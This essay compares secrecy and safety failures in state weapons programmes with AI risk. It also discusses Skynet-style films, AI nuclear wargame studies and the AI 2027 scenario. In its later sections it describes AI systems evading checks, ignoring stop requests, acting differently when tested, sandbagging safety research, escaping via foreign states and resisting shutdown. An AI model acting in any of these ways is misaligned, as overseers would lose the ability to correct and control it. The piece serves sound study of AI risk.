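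Some safeguards against losing control of an AI system conflict with safeguards against its use in a coup. A system that always obeys its commander is easy to shut down, but it would also help its commander carry out a coup. One that refuses illegal orders is safer in a dictator's hands, but its makers have to trust its judgement about what is illegal, and it might refuse a legitimate order by mistake. Dividing authority over the system among several people or institutions avoids some of this difficulty, and so does letting outsiders check that nobody has secretly trained it to favour one person.

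An attempted coup could also end in loss of control. The plotters would have to give the AI system wide powers, and they couldn't ask ordinary staff to monitor it, because the staff might object or reveal the plot. If the system had goals of its own, hardly anyone could stop it.

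## What happened in earlier secret state programmes?

Foreign spies often infiltrated earlier programmes that were kept secret from the public, and some programmes hid dangers from the people best placed to deal with them. Programmes also tended to continue with a new purpose after the original one lapsed. There are exceptions, including a secretive reactor programme with an excellent safety record. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because historians can study only the programmes that governments have admitted to or failed to hide, and they research disasters more than decades of competent work.

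### Who knew about the Manhattan Project?

In March 1942 President Roosevelt approved work on an atomic bomb and demanded "absolute secrecy", in a note that Wellerstein reproduces in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Scientists had discussed nuclear fission openly until shortly before. Refugee physicists in America proposed in 1939 that everyone stop publishing on it, but most of their colleagues agreed only in 1940, after the war had begun, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The army took over in 1942, partly because the programme's leaders thought soldiers would keep secrets better.

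General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Small teams worked on separate parts of the project and could not discuss their work with each other. The army split factory blueprints into pieces that revealed little on their own, and workers at one uranium plant were told a plausible but false story about what they were making. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories wrote down what information their scientists could exchange and who could exchange it.

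Many scientists thought compartmentalisation slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because nobody put together what different groups knew about producing uranium-235. That figure is one critic's estimate, and there is no way to test it. His colleague Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the rules made a very hard job harder. In September 1945 another physicist, James Franck, conceded that the officers had needed to be strict but said the policy had wasted talent and precious time. Groves, however, believed that people worked better when they stuck to their own tasks.

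Compartmentalisation also created a safety problem at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited and realised that workers might store enough enriched uranium in one place to start a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons, which makes a much smaller amount dangerous. Feynman went to Oak Ridge with instructions to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its engineers learned how the physics worked. The army agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

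Congress knew very little about the Manhattan Project. The project was first funded with money meant for the army's engineers, but by early 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the following year. Officials then briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June. Congress approved the money as part of an item called "expediting production", which Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts at $800 million. Nobody questioned the item in the floor debates.

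A year later the project employed about 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, and Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman, threatened to demand an investigation. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that he had met Engel and two colleagues and told them he didn't know the nature of the project himself. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel and four other congressmen visited Oak Ridge that May. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman inspect another of the sites. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb about two weeks after he became president.

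Soviet intelligence had much better access. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, which were apparently mostly careless talk, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). They broke up Soviet spying at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed quick action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and David Greenglass, an army sergeant, were soon passing on secrets from Los Alamos. The project's security staff didn't learn of any spying there until late summer 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the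 American plutonium bomb.

There is no evidence that German spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Its secrecy may therefore have worked against Germany, the enemy the project was meant to beat, but not against the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival.

### Could the bomb set the air on fire?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If an explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become head of Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in a 1991 interview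 published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Emil Konopinski then studied the question in more detail, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. Fusion would heat the nuclei, the nuclei would pass energy to nearby electrons, and the electrons would radiate much of it away. The fire could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. The physicists therefore calculated a "safety factor", the energy lost divided by the energy gained, and any value above 1 meant the fire would die out.

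Where the three physicists didn't know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, such as by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided at high enough energy. Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, and its lowest value was only about 1.6, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. This minimum was at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air that much would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than anyone was planning. In so large a fireball, the electrons would also lose energy even faster. The physicists still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

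Bethe also had a simpler argument for the public, which compared the bomb to stars. The material around an exploding bomb would be much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions would be less frequent there, and even stars take billions of years to burn.

People often quote odds of about three in a million for the catastrophe, but the figure is poorly sourced. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he had approved the test after a calculation put the risk slightly below a certain limit. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives it as three in a million, which is nine times higher. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of the catastrophe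 happening.

The episode is partly to the project's credit. A few scientists raised an alarming possibility, their leaders took it seriously, and experts settled the question using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. But secrecy still had an effect. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe thought Compton kept worrying because he had never seen the calculations, and the report stayed classified until 1973. Outsiders couldn't read the analysis meant to reassure them until 14 years after Compton's interview.

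By the time of the first test, called Trinity, the idea that the bomb would destroy the world had become a joke, and the physicist Enrico Fermi took bets on it the night before. Groves was annoyed at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people down, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

The Manhattan Project did hide a more ordinary danger of its first bomb test, the fallout. Officials were in a hurry because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and they wanted him to know whether the bomb worked. They set it off in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, after a night of storms, without warning the families who lived downwind. The army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Congress first extended compensation to New Mexicans downwind of the test in 2025, after most of those exposed had died.

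### Carrying on after the German threat had gone

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum, and they never built the huge factories it would have needed. But the Americans believed until 1944 that Germany was well ahead of them, the historian Houghton writes.

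In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research, captured documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reports that Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called them irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The Americans first tested their own bomb eight months after the documents were captured.

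Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. In his own account, Rotblat wrote that the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed that most were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

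Secrecy made it harder for Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos to influence others. The intelligence chief there forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Security officers had also compiled a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held territory with the secrets of the bomb. The chief admitted the file was worthless after Rotblat disproved the details.

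In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Because the petition was secret, it had to go through official channels, and Groves held on to it until 1 August. Truman does not seem to have seen it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

Officials still had a reason to continue the project after Germany dropped out, because the war with Japan continued. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Many of the project's scientists had joined because of Germany, but the work went on after that reason was gone, and by 1949 the United States had around 170 bombs.

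American experts overestimated the Germans and then underestimated the Soviets. Houghton notes that they thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, which was almost four years too late.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

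The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States already had several times as many.

Secrecy on both sides helped produce the mistaken American belief in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and foreigners couldn't inspect the sites. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that gave him good reason to doubt the gap, but he couldn't use them to answer his critics without revealing the flights, which he didn't want to do.

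The correction did little to slow the American programme. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Officials could give other reasons for them, such as ensuring that enough would survive a surprise attack. Even so, the precedent suggests that a state might continue an AI race after learning that its rival isn't racing.

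### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On or about 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, gave the best-known account of the cause. A worker had removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of a machine that dried spores. He left a note but didn't record the removal in the official logbook, and the next shift started the machine without a filter. Alibek heard this second-hand, so some details may be wrong.

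The cover story worked surprisingly well. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. He changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Two local pathologists helped the investigation by hiding tissue samples from the authorities for 13 years. The team's 1994 paper in *Science* showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The laboratory may have released less than a gram of spores.

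In this case secrecy hid the danger from doctors who were trying to work out what was killing their patients. It also protected the programme. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force in 1975, but it expanded its work on them afterwards and continued for years after the leak. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended by itself. The same laboratory practices could have caused a far worse outbreak with a contagious disease.

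A state can end a weapons programme, as the United States did in 1969, when President Nixon ended its offensive biological weapons programme. A review had found that the weapons were unreliable and added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, so the programme was easier to give up than one the armed forces badly wanted.

### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but its type of reactor was developed from those the Soviet Union used to make plutonium for bombs, and the nuclear industry had stayed secretive. On 26 April 1986, operators running a safety test on reactor 4 had broken several rules and left the reactor very unstable. When one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds.

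The button lowered control rods into the core. Control rods absorb neutrons, which slows the chain reaction, but these had a graphite section beneath the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rods started to descend and the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, the reaction there briefly sped up. This hardly mattered in normal operation, but that night almost all the rods were near the top of the core, so nearly all of them had this effect at once.

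Soviet engineers had known about the flaw since at least 1983, when tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed it. The designers told other organisations that they would change the control rods, but they hadn't done so at Chernobyl, and the operators' instructions didn't explain the danger. Soviet officials left the flaw out of the account they gave to an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986, and foreign experts put most of the blame on the operators. Those experts revised their judgement in 1992 and gave much more weight to the design.

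About 30 people died within a few months, and radiation probably caused many more cancer deaths, though estimates vary widely. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The operators had an off switch and used it, but they misunderstood what it did. A better-informed crew might never have let the reactor get into that state. The Soviet Union kept using reactors of the same type because it needed the electricity, but it modified the rods.

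### Malware that spread beyond its targets

The Stuxnet worm targeted uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which wasn't connected to the internet. The worm could spread on USB sticks and across local networks. When it found the right industrial controllers, it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens replayed readings from normal operation. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built the worm, but neither government has formally admitted this.

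A security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, after it had left Natanz. By September it had infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran but others in more than 100 countries. It did little harm elsewhere because its makers had written it to attack only one specific arrangement of equipment, and to stop spreading in June 2012. Secrecy had lasted long enough for the operation to work. But once the worm had escaped, its makers couldn't recall it, and anyone could study how it worked.

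EternalBlue, the tool behind WannaCry, had no such limits. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers, and is widely reported to have been written by the NSA. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool, but the public still doesn't know how. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it, and the group published EternalBlue in April.

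On 12 May other hackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, hospitals and doctors' surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher slowed the attack within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

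The NSA's secrecy hid a danger in this case, since every Windows user's computer had the flaw and, as far as anyone knows, only the agency could have got it fixed. A defender of the agency could point out that the flaw had yielded valuable intelligence and that the victims had had two months to install the fix. The United States still keeps some flaws secret for its own use. In November 2017 the White House published the rules officials use to decide which to disclose.

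Stolen model weights would be much more like EternalBlue than like stolen bomb plans. Soviet engineers needed years and enormous factories to build a weapon from the design Fuchs gave Moscow, while a hacker could use EternalBlue the day it leaked. A thief with a copy of a frontier model would be somewhere in between, because running the model takes expensive chips.

### A secret programme with a strong safety record

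The US Navy's first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The navy has since accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation, and says it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that significantly harmed people or the environment. Most of the design details are secret. The safety claim comes from the programme itself, but a serious accident near a port would have been hard to hide for 70 years.

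The record isn't perfect. Two American nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, the *Thresher* with 129 people aboard and the *Scorpion* with 99. Investigators didn't blame a reactor accident for either, although the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down as it sank, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The navy then changed its procedures so crews could restore power faster.

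The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and its reactors did the same job, so secrecy can't explain the difference between the two navies' safety records. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks. Nine died after a reactor accident on K-27 in 1968, and ten in an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 in 1985.

Much of the explanation probably lies in how Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American programme from 1949 to 1982. He was responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, so he couldn't pass a problem on to another department. He held posts in both the navy and the civilian atomic agency, which gave him some independence from admirals who wanted ships sooner. He interviewed candidates for officer posts himself, insisted on cautious designs, and made captains report even minor faults directly to his office. His successors serve eight-year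 terms, far longer than most military postings.

Rickover's crews also learned how their reactors worked. They trained on full-size reactors on land and studied the physics as well as the procedures. The navy kept secrets from foreign navies but let its operators understand the machine, whereas secrecy at Chernobyl, and at Oak Ridge before Feynman's visit, kept important information from the people doing the work. Rickover's programme also had some outside scrutiny, since he often testified to Congress and civilian safety experts with clearances reviewed new designs.

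The US Navy's reactor programme also had advantages that an AGI project would lack. A reactor failure was obviously bad for the navy, because it could kill a crew and lead foreign ports to turn away American ships. Engineers understood the basic physics well and spent decades improving similar reactors, learning from each one. A project racing to build the first system of its kind would have little such experience.

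### How much is AI like a bomb?

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Chessen and the Pentagon's first chief AI officer, Martell, stresses that an atomic bomb has a single purpose, whereas AGI might be as general as electricity. They think a closed military project would be bad at spreading AGI through the economy, and prefer the public Apollo programme as a model. The bomb is a better comparison if superintelligence arrives in the sudden jump that Katzke and Futerman describe.

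A bomb doesn't copy itself, look for a way out of the building or behave differently during inspections. For the risk of losing control, this is its most important difference from AI. The people who wanted to control the bomb had to worry about accidents and about each other. Stuxnet could copy itself, but it only followed rules written in advance. Nothing these programmes made could work out what its operators were planning and act to prevent it. AI agents already do a little of this. In OpenAI's July test, agents tried to avoid a check they believed was coming. History is therefore a better guide to how secretive organisations handle warnings than to how a very capable AI system would behave.

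Konopinski and his colleagues could also draw reassurance about the bomb from physics, by comparing energy gained with energy lost and adding a margin for what they didn't know. Nobody has an equation that predicts whether an AI model will pursue the goals its makers intended. Developers can test the model, but tests cover only some situations.

Bomb designers sometimes miscalculated, even though they worked in one of the best-understood branches of science. In March 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, and had overlooked a reaction that made it contribute a great deal. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Nobody had deceived the designers, and secrecy probably didn't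 cause the mistake.

Private companies mattered in the 1940s too. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium. But no company had built an atomic bomb before the government wanted one, and none could sell one to anybody else, so most of the experts either worked for the project or had no way to compete with it. AI companies already have trained models, staff and paying customers. A government that tried to repeat the Manhattan Project would have to take over a working industry or depend on it, and its officials would know less about the technology than the people they supervised. Groves also knew less than his physicists, but he could be fairly sure that no other American laboratory was about to build a bomb first.

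## How well does Skynet describe the danger?

The Terminator films are right that a military might give a machine too much control because it is fast and has worked well so far, and that trying to switch it off could be the most dangerous moment. But they are misleading about the machine itself. A dangerous AI system wouldn't have to be conscious or hate anyone, and its operators might never notice when it became dangerous. Some less famous films describe the danger more accurately.

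### Three versions of Skynet

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a new defence computer that the company Cyberdyne Systems built for the American nuclear command. According to Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, the military trusted it to run everything, and it came to see all humans as a threat, including those on its own side. It decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them and started a nuclear war. Reese doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off.

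*Terminator 2* (1991) explains why Skynet attacks. Cyberdyne's computers fly uncrewed stealth bombers perfectly, so Congress funds Skynet and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns faster and faster, and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

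In *Terminator 3* (2003), the military's own software developers build Skynet. When a virus spreads through the world's computers, the general in charge gives Skynet control of the defence network so that it can remove the virus. The virus turns out to be Skynet itself. The heroes look for a central computer to destroy and discover that there isn't one, because the program is running on thousands of machines around the world.

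The 1991 film gives the most believable account of how an army might get into this position, because each step looks sensible after the previous one succeeds. The 2003 film comes closest to depicting permanent loss of control, because Skynet has spread beyond its operators' reach.

Secrecy plays a smaller part in the 1991 film than people may remember. Congress votes to fund Skynet, so its existence can hardly be a secret. But the film does give an exaggerated but recognisable picture of compartmentalisation at Cyberdyne, whose engineers aren't told that the chip they are copying came from a destroyed Terminator. When the lead engineer, Miles Dyson, once asked about its origin, his superiors told him not to ask. He learns what his work will lead to only after Sarah Connor comes to his house to kill him.

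### Three Cold War films

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is much more directly about a secret government programme. The United States builds a computer inside a mountain and gives it control of the nuclear arsenal, so that no frightened or angry person can start a war. The designers seal it in to stop enemies from tampering with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart that the Americans hadn't known about, and the two machines demand to talk to each other. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles, and one destroys a Soviet town before the governments give in. When engineers then try to disarm the warheads during routine maintenance, Colossus detonates two missiles in their silos. By the end it rules the world and promises to abolish war, which is roughly what its makers wanted it to do.

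The protection against sabotage also kept out the people who needed to repair the machine. NSPM-11's rule that suppliers must not be able to disable a military system carries a similar risk.

In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviets have built a "Doomsday Machine" that will wipe out life on Earth if a nuclear bomb hits their country. They made it automatic and impossible to switch off because a threat they could withdraw would be less frightening. But they haven't told anyone, because the premier was saving the news for a party congress. A state that secretly automated its nuclear retaliation would likewise accept all the risk of an accident and get no deterrence.

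The computer in *WarGames* (1983) has no hostile feelings. The Air Force puts it in charge of launching missiles after some officers fail to turn their keys in a surprise test. A teenager hacks into it and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. He stops playing, but the computer carries on, showing the military a fake Soviet attack and searching for the real launch codes. Something slightly similar really happened in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and officers briefly saw what looked like a huge Soviet attack.

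*WarGames* is also the film that best fits the hacking incidents of 2026, in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations after the company had told them they were in a simulation.

### What the films get right and wrong

Militaries do automate weapons for speed. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because sailors might have only seconds to react. People make the same argument about nuclear weapons. An opinion piece in Common Dreams says that missiles from Russia or China would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that some launched from submarines could arrive in as little as five minutes. That time pressure is real, but the writer gives no evidence for the claim that planners have brought AI into nuclear decisions because of it.

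Skynet's response to the shutdown attempt is also more plausible than it seems. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and a very capable AI system. People fear that the system will soon be too powerful to stop, and the system expects them to try to shut it down. Each might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. This is roughly the plot of the 1991 film. The dilemma arises only with a system that could win such a conflict, and the models that ignored stop requests in tests were far from capable of that.

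The sudden awakening is the least realistic part of the Skynet story. Skynet keeps learning after the military switches it on and turns against its operators within a month. Today's models normally stop learning once training ends, so bad goals would probably arise before anyone relied on the system. Staff could still miss these goals, because models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result.

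An AI system can outmanoeuvre people without being conscious, because it needs only a goal and the ability to plan. In the films Skynet rebels after becoming self-aware, so viewers may wrongly conclude that a machine without feelings is safe. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk quoted by NDTV, illustrates the difference between consciousness and intelligence by comparing a mouse with the chess computer Deep Blue. The mouse can feel pain and Deep Blue felt nothing, but only Deep Blue could beat a grandmaster.

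An AI doesn't need malice to be dangerous. *AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site topontiki.gr, argues that even Skynet doesn't hate people and attacks them because it sees them as a threat to its existence. That is a fair reading of its nuclear launch in 1997, though the extermination camps that follow look a lot like hatred. Rendall and colleagues quote a better comparison from the physicist Stephen Hawking, that someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without having anything against ants.

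Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to keep a military network running during cyberattacks, and has trained it by rewarding it for every minute the network stayed up. An engineer who wants to take the network down for repairs threatens that uptime, just as a hacker does. If nobody taught the agent to treat the two differently, it might lock them both out.

The robot soldiers are there mostly because film is a visual medium. Real autonomous weapons exist, and in 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. But a capable system might do more damage by hacking, or by persuading people to help it. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with instructions and a promise of world domination.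 If one accepted, the system would have escaped with the help of a state that wanted to catch up.

### Real machines for nuclear war

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former officers who talked after the Cold War. Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis, before any attack. Its sensors would then look for the light, tremors and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and it would check whether the lines to the military high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the lines were dead, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

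Perimeter's designers reportedly considered and rejected a version with no people in it. The system was therefore less automatic than its nickname, "dead hand", suggests.

Some of the people who worked on Perimeter thought it made a mistaken war less likely. Without it, a leader who received a warning had a few minutes to launch his missiles or risk losing them. With it, he could wait to see whether the attack was real, knowing that someone would retaliate if he died. This is a good argument, and it shows that automation can give people more time to think, but it depends on the sensors being right in conditions nobody had ever tested. The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, so it can't have done much to deter the Americans.

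Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because five missiles seemed far too few for the start of a nuclear war, ground radars showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

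Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so people may overstate his role when they say he saved the world. But the warning came less than four weeks after the Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, when relations with Washington were terrible. An automatic system that passed on the satellites' report would have lacked Petrov's most useful contribution, his knowledge of what a real attack ought to look like.

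A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy and could probably produce Petrov's reasoning if asked, but it might not do so reliably.

### How AI models play at nuclear war

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one.

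The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
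| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, since both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. This is probably the most useful result for people who test such systems, because a laboratory that ran only games without deadlines might have called the model safe.

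The headline figure is less informative. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so escalation was a good strategy. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and dangerously tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might never come again. No people played the same game for comparison. Payne admits that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, but points out that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same scenarios, so the Cold War setting can't explain everything they did.

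A much larger test found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put separate multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. It used real countries and asked each question five times. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, and most of these were threats. A newer Gemini model recommended actual nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

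That is far below 95%, but the two figures measure different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with the two players making roughly 31 decisions per game between them. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games (1 − 0.981³¹) would include at least one. Decisions in a real crisis aren't independent, but a system that rarely gives terrible advice may still give some if officials consult it all day for two weeks.

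The answers weren't very stable either. Five attempts at the same escalation question all produced the same answer only 43% of the time, so an official who asked twice might well get two different recommendations. Seven of the eight models suggested nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the question matters. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

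*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an earlier study of five models, in which all tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most, in rare cases, resorted to extreme violence. The studies consistently show that models can be erratic in a crisis. We can't infer from them how often a model would advise a real government to escalate, because the results depend so much on the rules, the wording and the model.

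Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of those decisions. The likelier problem is that a president would base a decision on a model's faulty summary, a concern Danzig raised about humans in the loop. Outsiders can't run these tests on a classified model.

### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a nearly month-by-month story, in April 2025. AI researchers now refer to it almost as often as everyone else refers to Skynet.

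A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research and keeps the best ones from the public. China steals the weights of one. By the autumn of 2027, a system called Agent-4 is doing most of the research. The company's safety team finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. A whistleblower tells the press. A small committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and China is only about two months behind.

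The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor is charming, useful and very good at making money. People give it more and more authority, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. In the other, the committee locks Agent-4 out, brings in outside experts and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a few people end up with enormous power.

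This scenario adds a good deal to the Terminator version. The dangerous system gains power by doing its job well, and nobody has to connect it to the missiles at the start. The people in charge see a warning and argue about it, but fear of a rival makes them reluctant to act. Secrecy matters because so few people can examine the evidence before the leak.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the guesses in a long chain are unlikely to all come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This is a good reason not to treat the story as a prediction, but a weaker argument against the general danger, since other stories could lead to the same outcome.

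A physicist who writes as "titotal" criticised the calculations behind the dates. The forecasters had given a lot of weight to a curve on which the length of task that AI can handle doubles faster and faster. If, for example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. On such a curve, very powerful AI arrives within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and later published a new model with later dates. They had said from the start that 2027 was not their middle estimate, and Kokotajlo's own was 2028.

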